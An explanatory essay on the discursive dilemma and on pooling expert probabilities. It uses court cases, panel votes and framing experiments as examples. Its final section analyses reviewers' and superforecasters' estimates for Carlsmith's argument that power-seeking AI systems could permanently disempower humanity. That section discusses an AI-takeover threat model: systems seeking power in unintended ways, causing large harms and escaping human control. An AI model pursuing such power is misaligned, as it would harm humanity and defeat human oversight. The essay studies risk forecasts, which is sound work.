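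The justices had to settle three questions. The first was whether the confession was coerced, which would mean the trial court was wrong to admit it. The second was whether a conviction can stand despite such an error if the error was harmless. The third was whether this error was harmless, meaning that beyond a reasonable doubt it did not contribute to the conviction. Fulminante was entitled to a new trial if and only if the confession was coerced and either such an error always requires a new trial or this one was not harmless.

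| | Coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, by their own answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Souter | No | Yes | No answer | No |
| Majority | Yes (5 to 4) | Yes (5 to 4) | No (5 to 3) | No (5 to 4) |

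The majority answers to the three questions require a new trial, but only four of the nine justices would have granted one based on their own answers. Kennedy wrote that he did not think the confession was coerced, but that he would accept the majority's view on that question so that the Arizona court would have a clear mandate in a capital case. He voted for a new trial, which Fulminante won by 5 to 4. The Court therefore reached the verdict the premise-based procedure would have given.

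White and the three justices who agreed with him thought that a coerced confession can never be harmless. They considered whether this one was harmless only because the majority had ruled against them, and the result also depended on their answers to that third question. If they had declined to answer it, the vote would have been 3 to 1 that the error was harmless, and the majority answers would have supported the conviction.

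The U.S. Supreme Court resolved a similar conflict the other way in *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co., Inc.* (1949). The Constitution allows federal courts to hear disputes between citizens of different states. In 1940 Congress extended this to disputes between citizens of a state and citizens of the District of Columbia, which is not a state. When an insurance company from the District sued a Virginia company in a federal court in Maryland, the justices had to decide whether the 1940 Act was constitutional. Either of two grounds would have been enough to uphold it. One was that the District counts as a state for this purpose. The other was that Congress's power to govern the District allows it to open the federal courts to the District's citizens.

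| | Does the District count as a state? | Is the power to govern the District enough? | Is the Act valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson, Black, Burton | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rutledge, Murphy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vinson, Douglas, Frankfurter, Reed | No | No | No |
| Majority | No (7 to 2) | No (6 to 3) | Yes (5 to 4) |

The Court upheld the Act, although a majority rejected each ground for doing so. The case has the same form as the criminal appeal described at the start, in which two judges would overturn a conviction for different reasons. All five justices who thought the Act valid voted according to their own reasoning, so the vote on the conclusion decided the case. If any one of them had deferred to the majority on the two grounds, as Kennedy later did on coercion, the Court would have struck down the Act 5 to 4.

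These two well-known cases show that dilemmas happen in practice and can decide important questions, but they don't show how common dilemmas are. Finding that out would require counting all the cases in which judges answered several connected questions, including the many in which their answers agreed.

### Panels that vote on the parts and the whole

Scientific and regulatory panels also vote separately on parts of a problem and on an overall question, but a conflict between these votes is not always a discursive dilemma. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration commonly asks its medical device advisory panels whether there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe, whether there is reasonable assurance that it is effective, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

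The first two answers do not logically settle the third. A panelist can accept that a device is reasonably safe and that it works, but think the benefit too small to justify the remaining risk. Another may find the evidence of effectiveness inadequate, but still expect the benefits to outweigh the risks for patients who have no other treatment. A panel that votes yes on safety, yes on effectiveness and no on the balance has therefore not contradicted itself, and most of its members may hold that combination of views.

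A panel's votes may be surprising, but they form a discursive dilemma only if no single person could consistently give all the same answers. The device panel would face one if its members agreed to recommend a device exactly when it was both safe and effective, and majorities found it safe and found it effective, but a majority voted against recommending it.

### Which procedure people prefer

The Supreme Court followed the premises in one case and the conclusion in the other. Experiments suggest that ordinary people have no fixed preference either. For *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), Bonnefon asked 1,092 people in France how a committee of seven should decide whether an employee has the right profile for a new position. In one version, the position requires someone young and trilingual. Four of the seven committee members think the employee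 is young and four think she is trilingual, but only two think she is both. Participants read descriptions of both procedures, then rated which one they agreed with more and which was simpler.

Bonnefon varied two features of the story. The position was either one that many people coveted or one that nobody wanted, and the second requirement was either speaking three languages or having strong experience managing teams, which young people seldom have. The table shows the share of participants who preferred separate votes on the requirements.

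| | Young and trilingual | Young and experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wants the position | 35% | 42% |
| The position is coveted | 50% | 52% |

Some of the rest favoured a single vote on the profile, and others had no preference. Separate votes would give the employee the position, and participants liked them better when this was good news for her. They also liked them slightly better when the two requirements rarely go together, perhaps because they thought it unrealistic to insist on someone whom most of the committee considered both young and experienced. Both effects were small, explaining 1.5% and 0.5% of the variation in preferences respectively. How simple participants found each procedure explained about 16%, and most found the single vote simpler.

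In this study, different people read different versions. Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, tested whether the same person would switch. In the first experiment, 260 people saw the answers of seven evaluators and had to decide whether an employee was "competent and motivated". Four evaluators considered the employee competent and four considered the employee motivated, but only two considered the employee both. After two short unrelated tasks, the participants saw the same pattern of answers with the labels "incompetent" and "unmotivated".

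A second experiment, with 244 other people, replaced "and" with "or". Three of the seven evaluators thought the employee competent and three thought him motivated, while five thought he was at least one of the two. The conclusion vote therefore supports the description, but the premise-based procedure does not.

| | Accepted the positive description | Accepted the negative description |
|---|---|---|
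| "And" (premise-based procedure supports it) | 61% | 45% |
| "Or" (conclusion vote supports it) | 57% | 44% |

Changing the labels therefore moved the result by 16 percentage points in the first experiment and 13 in the second. In all four cases, most participants chose the outcome better for the employee, whether that meant following the premises or the conclusion.

The switch may be reasonable. The negative labels reverse what the evaluators believe about the employee, so they also change which error would harm him. Bonnefon suggests that people may choose the procedure less likely to lead to the error they most want to avoid. A panel that mainly wants to avoid accepting a false conclusion can have good reason to prefer a conclusion vote. But the experiments do not show whether participants reasoned this way or simply reacted to the words. Their scores on kindness, concern for fairness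 and enjoyment of careful thought did not predict how far they switched. All of them saw the positive version first, so the order may also have influenced them.

They were also judging other people's votes on paper, whereas panelists have their own opinions to defend. *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists* (Bonnefon, 2011) describes two jury studies that come closer to a real panel. In one, juries that first tried to agree on the facts worked more carefully and were more satisfied than those that started from the verdict. In the other, an experiment with mock juries, members whose side lost were more content with the decision if the group had settled the facts first. People may therefore be happier with a premise-based discussion once they have taken part in one, even if few would choose it beforehand. Some may not understand the premise-based procedure well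 enough to choose it, since Bonnefon found while preparing his materials that many people could not apply it correctly when asked.

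## What changes when experts give probabilities

Experts who are unsure about a claim can give a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. This creates another way for a panel to find every step of an argument likely but the conclusion unlikely, which can happen even when the panel has only one member.

### One person and six steps

In a premise chain, people assess each step assuming that the earlier steps hold. Suppose someone gives each of six steps an 80% probability on that assumption. If the conclusion is true exactly when all six steps hold, its probability is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. This person can consistently think that each step is probably true given the earlier ones and that the conclusion is probably false. This illustrates the multiplication effect, in which one person's probability for several claims together can be far below their probability for each.

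The effect grows with the number of steps. For the conclusion to reach 50%, equally likely steps must each have a probability of about 71% if there are two, 89% if there are six and 97% if there are twenty.

A contradiction appears only if the person turns the probabilities into yes-or-no answers, for example by accepting everything above 50%. They would then accept all six steps and deny what follows from them. The lottery paradox is a similar problem. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who accepts every claim that is at least 99% likely will accept that each ticket will lose, and also that one will win. In *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, Douven and Romeijn used work on this paradox to prove a variant of List and Pettit's theorem. Their version also covers some voting rules that do not settle each question separately.

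The two problems share some arithmetic, with probabilities in place of vote shares. As shown earlier, a panel that judges six premises and a conclusion avoids contradictions if it accepts only claims that more than 6/7 of its members support. For the same reason, a person judging those seven claims avoids contradictions by accepting only the ones to which they assign a probability above 6/7. The safe threshold rises with the number of claims, so no fixed threshold below 100% works for every argument.

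### Telling the two effects apart

The multiplication effect can occur even when all members agree, but a discursive dilemma requires members who doubt different steps. The average probability for each step is not enough to tell which of the two is present, as these three panels of six members illustrate.

| Panel | Members' answers | Mean for each step | Mean for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
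| Identical members | Everyone gives every step 80% | 80% | 26% |
| Scattered doubts | Everyone gives five steps 95% and a different sixth step 5% | 80% | 4% |
| One sceptic | Five members give every step 95%, and one gives every step 5% | 80% | 61% |

If members had to answer yes or no to each question, the panel with scattered doubts would face the same discursive dilemma as the six-member panel described at the start. The panel with one sceptic would accept both the steps and the conclusion by five to one. The panel of identical members would unanimously accept every step and reject the conclusion, but each member's own answers would then be inconsistent, so the inconsistency would come from rounding their probabilities and not from combining their views.

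Readers with each member's full set of answers can separate the two effects by comparing the member's probability for the conclusion with their lowest probability for any step. The identical members each have a lowest step probability of 80% and a conclusion probability of 26%, so multiplication accounts for the whole difference. With scattered doubts, each member's lowest step probability is 5%, and multiplying by the other five only reduces it to 4%. Real panels may well be mixed, with some members strongly doubting one step and others slightly doubting them all.

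### Averages of products and products of averages

A panel can average its members' probabilities for each step of an argument and multiply the averages, which follows the premise-based procedure. Or each member can multiply their own probabilities, and the panel can average the results, which follows the conclusion-based procedure. The table compares the two methods for two pairs of experts who assess a two-step argument.

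| Expert 1's steps | Expert 2's steps | Product of means | Mean of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% | 25% | 41% |
| 90%, 10% | 10%, 90% | 25% | 9% |

The gap between the last two columns is the covariance of the experts' answers. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be expert i's probabilities for the two steps, and let ā and b̄ be the means over n experts. Then

mean of aᵢbᵢ = āb̄ + (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄).

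This follows from writing each answer as the mean plus a deviation, multiplying out, and averaging. The terms that contain only one deviation average to zero, because deviations from a mean cancel. That leaves the product of the means plus the covariance, which is the average product of the deviations.

In the first row, Expert 1 is 0.4 above the mean on both steps and Expert 2 is 0.4 below it on both. Each expert's product of deviations is 0.16, so the covariance is 0.16 and the result is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. In the second row, each expert is above the mean on one step and below it on the other, so the covariance is −0.16 and the result is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The covariance is positive when experts who are more confident of one step tend to be more confident of the other, and negative when they tend to be less confident of it.

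The contract case also has a negative covariance. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the judges' average is 2/3 on each premise, and the product is 4/9. Their average on the conclusion is 1/3, so the covariance is −1/9. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019) uses the same kind of conversion. The three averages are consistent as probabilities, because two claims that are each 2/3 likely can have as little as a 1/3 chance of both being true. The contradiction returns if the court accepts every claim with an average above one half and rejects the others.

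For longer arguments, the formula works one step at a time. The mean probability that the first k steps all hold equals the mean for the first k − 1 steps times the mean for step k, plus the covariance between the two. Multiplying the averages gives 26% in all three panels of six. The covariances add nothing when the members are identical, subtract 22 percentage points when doubts are scattered, and add 35 when there is one sceptic.

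### Averaging conditional probabilities

Averaging the experts' probabilities for every event, including "both steps hold", is called linear pooling. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) lists it as one of the two most common and best-studied methods, along with logarithmic pooling, which uses geometric means. Under linear pooling with equal weights, the panel's probability for step B if step A holds is

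Σ Pᵢ(A) Pᵢ(B if A) / Σ Pᵢ(A).

This is an average of the experts' conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability each expert gave to the condition. For the expert who answered 90% twice and the one who answered 10% twice, it is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1), or 82%. Multiplying by 50% for the first step gives 41%, which matches the mean of the products. A simple average of the conditional probabilities is 50%, which would give 25% instead.

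The weights should differ because the truth of the first step would be evidence about which expert is right. Suppose that one expert's view of the whole argument is right and that each is equally likely to be the one. If the first step turned out to be true, Bayes' rule would shift the odds from even to 9 to 1 in favor of the expert who had given it 90% over the one who had given it 10%. The second step would then be 82% likely. A simple average gives half the weight on the second step to the expert who thought the first would probably fail.

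In a long chain, the weights keep changing. The next table shows the panel's probability for each step given the earlier ones.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averages (all three panels) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 26% |
| Weighted, scattered doubts | 80% | 77% | 73% | 67% | 54% | 24% | 4% |
| Weighted, one sceptic | 80% | 94% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 61% |

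The sceptic has almost no weight after the first step, so the panel's later answers are close to those of the other five. When doubts are scattered, each step that holds reduces the weight of the member who doubted it. By the sixth step, the one member who doubts that step has 79% of the weight, so its pooled probability falls to 24%.

The weights rest on the assumption that someone who is right about one step is more likely to be right about the next, which may be false. An engineer might misjudge how soon a technology will arrive but know better than the rest of the panel how it would fail. If skill at one step doesn't predict skill at another, a simple average of the conditional probabilities may be more accurate, although the panel's figure for the conclusion will then differ from the average of its members' figures. Whether people judge conditional probabilities well is a separate question.

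### Why linear pooling does not preserve independence

Suppose the expert who gave both steps 90% and the expert who gave both 10% each regard the steps as independent, meaning that neither step affects the chances of the other. Linear pooling gives each step a probability of 50% and both together 41%. If the steps were independent, the probability of both would be only 25%. The pooled probabilities therefore treat the steps as dependent, even though both experts consider them independent.

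Whether this is a fault depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with each bias equally likely. The flips are independent once the bias is known, but someone who doesn't know it should treat a first head as evidence that the second flip will also land heads, and so give two heads a probability of 41%. If the experts disagree about some common factor behind both steps, the pooled link is reasonable. If the steps are more like flips of two different coins with unrelated biases, the right figure is 25%.

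### Estimates of other quantities

Claussen and Røisland (2005), in *Collective economic decisions and the discursive dilemma*, extended the dilemma to quantities such as interest rates. In their version, a group faces the dilemma when the conclusion it calculates from its collective estimates of the premises differs from its collective estimate of the conclusion.

One of their examples is a committee that sets the interest rate by adding the neutral real rate, 2 points for inflation and half the output gap, which measures how far the economy is from its normal capacity. The first member estimates a neutral rate of 2.1% and a gap of 2.6%, and so favours an interest rate of 5.4%. The second estimates 3.0% and 1.0% and favours 5.5%, and the third estimates 2.2% and 1.2% and favours 4.8%. The median of the three favoured rates is 5.4%, but the formula gives 4.8% when the committee uses the median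 estimates of the neutral rate and the gap. If it uses averages instead of medians, both methods give 5.2%.

Claussen and Røisland prove that averaging never causes a dilemma if the connection rule is linear, as it is here, and that under any other rule some estimates will cause one. With medians, a dilemma is possible under any rule that has two or more premises. With only one premise, it is possible only when the conclusion rises with the premise over part of the range and falls over another part.

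*A quantitative discursive dilemma* (Claussen and Røisland 2007; journal version 2010) extended the analysis to a wider class of rules that settle each variable separately. Multiplication is not linear, so when one quantity is the product of others, the panel's averages or medians for those quantities can be inconsistent with one another. Dietrich and List illustrate this with a panel that forecasts GDP, which equals output per worker times the number of workers.

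| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

The median inputs imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, and the average inputs imply 3,090 billion. Both medians are Expert 3's estimates, so a panel that started from them would report the lowest of the three GDP forecasts. The GDP implied by the average inputs is 74 billion above the average forecast because the experts who expect higher output per worker expect fewer workers, which makes the covariance negative. The impossibility theorem described earlier implies that switching to another rule that treats each quantity separately would mean giving up some other condition.

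Claussen and Røisland (2010), in *The discursive dilemma in monetary policy*, asked whether committees make better interest-rate decisions by settling the premises first or by voting directly on the rate. In a standard economic model, settling the premises first tended to produce smaller expected losses when members disagreed about the model's parameters. Voting on the rate did better only in special cases where members were too confident of their own estimates.

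#### How rare agreement between the procedures is

Baharad, Neeman and Rubinchik (2020), in *The rarity of consistent aggregators*, studied opinions expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. They considered one rule that combines a person's opinions on the premises into a conclusion, and another that combines different people's opinions. If both rules are linear, the group gets the same result whichever rule it applies first. In general, though, pairs of rules with this property are extremely rare. A slight change to either rule in such a pair usually makes the order matter, but if the order already matters, a slight change to the rules does not fix that.

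The theorem treats any difference between the two procedures as a failure, however small, so it does not show that their answers usually differ greatly. Panels also don't choose their rules at random. When multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the conclusion's, for instance, both procedures agree exactly if the panel uses the geometric mean, which for two experts is the square root of the product of their probabilities. For the experts who answered 90%, 90% and 10%, 10%, the geometric mean is 30% for each step and 9% for the conclusion, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. But the geometric mean of their probabilities that the first step is false is also 30%, so the panel's probabilities for "true" and "false" would add up to only 60%.

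### Pooling the premises first

*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) adapts the premise-based procedure to probabilities. The panel chooses some events as premises and pools its members' probabilities for each separately. It then gives every other event a probability consistent with these. If the premises are rain and heat, the panel also needs to know how they are related to find the probability of both, and it could pool its members' estimates of the correlation. With rain at 60% and heat at 50%, the probability of both is 30% if they are uncorrelated, and about 20% if their correlation is −0.4.

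Combining members' probabilities for the premises lets a panel use their views on the parts of a complex event, and treat events as independent when its members agree that they are. With yes-or-no judgments, deciding each premise separately can leave dictatorship as the only option. Dietrich and List prove that, under comparable conditions, the panel's probability for each premise must instead be a weighted average of its members' probabilities, with the same weights for every premise. One version of the result assumes that some group of three or more premises is contradictory but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. It also assumes that if every member is certain that one premise implies another, the panel is certain of it too.

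Multiplying the panel's average probabilities for the premises may override its members' agreement about the conclusion. The expert who gave the two premises 90% and 10% and the one who gave them 10% and 90% both give the conclusion 9%, but this method gives it 25%. Dietrich and List reply that such agreement can be spurious, since the members may have reached it for different reasons. This defence is reasonable if each expert's doubt is probably a mistake that the other has corrected, but weaker if each has found a real flaw.

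If a panel must adopt any certainty that all its experts share, it cannot always treat the premises as independent. Suppose a conclusion is true only if two premises are both true. One expert is certain that only the first premise is true, and the other is certain that only the second is. Both are therefore certain that the conclusion is false, so the panel must give it a probability of 0%. But averaging their probabilities gives each premise 50%, and multiplying those averages as if the premises were independent gives the conclusion 25%.

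The results also depend on which events count as premises. Dietrich and List admit that there is no purely formal test, but suggest that a panel could look for claims stated in simple sentences, such as "it will rain", and leave out combinations such as "it will rain or snow". In a premise chain, every step after the first is a conditional probability, not an event, so their theorems do not directly cover the common practice of averaging the experts' estimates for each step.

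### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

A panel must also decide how to pool its experts' probabilities for a single question. It can use the mean, the median, or the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the panel converts each probability p into odds of p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n experts, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. For a single yes-or-no question, this is the same as logarithmic pooling with equal weights.

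Suppose three experts assess a two-step argument.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Expert 2 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Expert 3 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Mean | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 50% | 50% | 16% |

All three methods give 50% for each step, so multiplying the pooled steps gives 25%. Pooling the conclusions directly gives between 16% and 45%, depending on the method.

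The methods differ most in how they treat extreme answers. If Expert 3 lowered both steps from 10% to 1%, their probability for the conclusion would fall from 1% to 0.01%. The median would stay at 45% and the mean at about 30%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 16% to 4%. A single answer of 0% would reduce it to zero. This sensitivity is useful if experts can distinguish 1% from 0.01%, but harmful if they choose such numbers loosely.

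Dietrich and List point out that an average is meaningful only if the scale is not arbitrary. The mean averages probabilities, while the geometric mean of odds averages the logarithms of odds, so choosing between them means choosing a scale. The median is the same on both scales because it depends only on the order of the answers. It also resists outliers. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 visitors to an English fair had guessed the weight of an ox. The true weight was 1,198 pounds, and their median guess was 1,207, which a few absurd guesses would not have changed.

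When experts judge connected events, the result of geometric pooling can also depend on how the panel lists the possibilities. One expert gave both steps 90%, the other gave both 10%, and both think the steps independent. Taking the geometric mean of their odds for the conclusion gives it 17%. If the panel instead takes the geometric mean for each of the four possible outcomes (both steps hold, only the first, only the second, or neither) and scales the results to add up to 100%, the conclusion gets 25%. The second method preserves independence, but the panel has to explain why the two answers differ. Linear pooling gives 41% either way. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) describes a dilemma of this kind for supporters of geometric pooling and recommends linear pooling.

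## Two panels on a six-premise argument for AI catastrophe

Two panels have assessed the same argument that AI will cause a catastrophe, giving a probability for each of its steps and for its conclusion. The argument comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The panelists' individual answers are public, so anyone can check how much each panel's verdict depends on how the answers are combined.

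### The argument

The argument is about AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". Advanced means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Planning means that they make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. Strategically aware means that this model is accurate enough to show what they could gain from having power over people.

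| Premise | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
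| 4. High-impact failures | Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great harm, such as $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how well the future can go | 95% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold, so the argument is a premise chain. Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%.

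Carlsmith bases the first figure on his forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report. He thinks planning and strategic awareness would help with many tasks, but leaves a 20% chance that collections of specialised systems will do those tasks instead. On the third premise, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. He is less sure how hard it is to build one that behaves well in the situations it encounters, partly because testing should reveal many problems. If the first three premises hold, he expects some careless developers to use dangerous systems anyway, though earlier and smaller failures may serve as warnings. He notes that $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that damage on this scale is very far from disempowering humanity.

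Carlsmith treated these numbers as rough. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. A shorter version of the argument, with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, also gave about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

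### Nine reviewers

Open Philanthropy invited reviews of a draft of the report, and twelve of them are public, including the reviewers' probabilities. The reviewers answered a questionnaire (see, for example, Aschenbrenner 2021, *Alignment report reviewer questions*) about the probability of each premise, and then about the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios in which all six premises are true.

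Nine reviewers gave a number for every premise and for the conclusion. Of the other three, David Wallace gave no number for the last premise and an anonymous computer scientist gave none for the third. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, merged the premises into three and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which implies a 77% chance of catastrophe.

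The table shows the nine complete sets of answers, in percent. The products, counts, medians and means, and the other results below for this panel, are original calculations from those answers.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
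| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Answers of at least 50% | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
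| Median | 65 | 80 | 65 | 63 | 50 | 90 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Mean | 62 | 67 | 52 | 58 | 53 | 84 | 11.2 | 13.6 |

These answers are a historical record, not a guide to what the reviewers think now. Aschenbrenner gave his in the summer of 2021. Lifland's review was added to the public collection in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023.

#### Turning the answers into votes

Suppose each reviewer accepts any claim they consider at least 50% likely. Every premise then wins a majority, so under the premise-based procedure the panel concludes that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. But eight of the nine reviewers reject that conclusion.

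Both effects described earlier occur here. The discursive dilemma arises because each premise has majority support, but only four of the nine reviewers (Kokotajlo, Levinstein, Lifland and Nanda) accept all six, since the other five don't all reject the same premises. Of those four, only Kokotajlo accepts the conclusion. The other three don't because of the multiplication effect. Levinstein, for example, gives no premise less than 50%, but the product of his answers is 11%. Even Kokotajlo accepts the conclusion only because the figure he states for it is higher than the 44% his premises imply.

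The five who reject at least one premise have different objections.

- Aschenbrenner rejects the first, third and fifth premises. His main argument is that competition among many AI systems, people and countries would keep a dangerous system in check. Carlsmith's reply in the same document is that humans also compete with one another, yet chimpanzees have still lost power to humans as a whole.
- Garfinkel, in his own copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, rejects the same three premises but calls the third the most important disagreement. He points out that some failures are natural for a technology and others are not. Planes can easily crash, but no sensible way of making trousers produces trousers that explode. He considers it an open question which of these an AI that kills everyone would resemble more.
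- Tarsney and the anonymous reviewer reject only the fourth premise. The anonymous reviewer, who gives it 10%, expects warnings and corrections to prevent very harmful failures.
- Thorstad rejects every premise from the second to the fifth. He wanted a stronger argument that such systems would tend to seek power at all.

When the panel votes on the premises, it rejects each of these objections separately, even though the argument fails if any one of them is right.

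The dilemma also depends on the cut-off for acceptance. Levinstein and Tarsney both gave disempowerment exactly 50%. If acceptance required more than 50%, that premise would get only four votes, and the panel would reject the conclusion under either procedure. If 40% were enough, Tarsney would accept all six premises, and five of the nine reviewers would then do so. The dilemma therefore appears only if the cut-off is above 40% and no higher than 50%. The multiplication effect depends less on the cut-off. Five reviewers accept all six premises at 40%, and two do if acceptance requires more than 50%, but in both cases only one accepts the conclusion.

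#### Averaging the answers

Keeping the probabilities as numbers avoids the need for a cut-off, but the result then depends on how one pools them.

| Pooling method | Pool each premise, then multiply | Pool the stated conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| Mean | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6% | 1.4% |

The same nine people's judgments can therefore yield a group estimate anywhere from 1.4% to 13.6%. Starting from the premises rather than the conclusion nearly triples the estimate when medians are used, but cuts it by more than half when means are used.

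The medians behave much like the votes. A reviewer who gave every premise the panel's median probability would arrive at 9.6%, but no reviewer did. Six of the nine gave the conclusion a lower probability, and each of them was below the median on at least one premise. The anonymous reviewer was above the median on the first, third and fifth premises, but gave the fourth only 10% and ended up at about 2%. If the reviewer had given the fourth premise the median of 63%, the product would have been 14%. Taking the median of each premise discards such doubts whenever most of the panel does not share them.

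The means are higher for the conclusion partly because the answers are unevenly spread. Seven reviewers gave the conclusion 12% or less, while Lifland gave it 30% and Kokotajlo 65%. Those two answers make up 78% of the sum behind the mean.

The other reason is that reviewers who thought alignment difficult also tended to think that failures would lead to disempowerment (the correlation between the two answers is 0.91). The covariances described earlier raise the figure from 5.6% to 11.2%. Almost all of the remaining difference, from 11.2% to 13.6%, arises because Kokotajlo stated 65% rather than 44%.

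Linear pooling requires weights that favour reviewers who thought the earlier premises likely. Averaging each premise with these weights shows where in the argument the correlation matters.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 62% | 67% | 52% | 58% | 53% | 84% | 5.6% |
| Weighted mean | 62% | 64% | 62% | 66% | 74% | 94% | 11.2% |

The weighting slightly lowers the probability of the second premise, because some of the reviewers who were most confident about timelines doubted its claim about incentives. From the third premise on, the weighting gives the pessimists more weight. By the sixth, Kokotajlo and Lifland together have 71% of the weight. That may be too much, because the sixth premise is partly a question of ethics, and skill at forecasting technology may not help much in judging it.

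The panel is so small that one reviewer can change any of these results. Without Kokotajlo, the mean of the conclusions would fall from 13.6% to 7.2%. Without Thorstad, the geometric mean of odds would rise from 1.4% to 5.6%, and even the median would rise from 3.5% to about 6%. Adding back the three reviewers with incomplete answers, for twelve stated conclusions in all, raises the mean to about 17% and lowers the median to about 3%.

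#### How independent the answers are

For eight of the nine reviewers, the figure in the conclusion column is within one percentage point of the product of their own answers on the premises, so the column provides little independent check on those answers. Garfinkel wrote only that his answers implied 0.4%. In the discussion below *Reviews of “Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?”*, he said he was a little surprised by how small this was and would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo wrote in the same discussion that his real view was more pessimistic than the product, because he thought that splitting an argument into stages could bias the answer. Other reviewers might also have given different figures if they had been asked directly about the conclusion before seeing the premises.

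The reviewers had also seen Carlsmith's probabilities, and Aschenbrenner explicitly adopted three of them, for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. Agreement on those premises is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the reviewers had made their estimates without seeing his.

The reviewers also did not all answer the same questions. Aschenbrenner wrote that on the fifth premise he was mostly counting disempowerment that would be catastrophic, but he then gave only a 50% chance that such disempowerment would be a catastrophe. If he had already excluded the harmless cases, his probability for the sixth premise should have been much higher, and his conclusion could have been about 1% instead of 0.5%. Garfinkel found the fourth and fifth premises hard to judge separately, because $1 trillion of damage could come from anything from a financial crash to a pandemic.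 He would have preferred to skip the fourth and estimate disempowerment directly.

The answers are still useful because they show where each reviewer disagreed with the argument and how strongly. But the panel consisted only of people who were asked for a review and agreed to write one, so its averages describe them, not AI researchers or forecasters in general.

### Twenty-one superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company that works with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, supplied the second panel. Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $231,000 for the review. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered independently. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts.

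The questions then moved to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined. The forecasters made a last round of updates in May 2023. The final figures are the medians of everyone's most recent answers.

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
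| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
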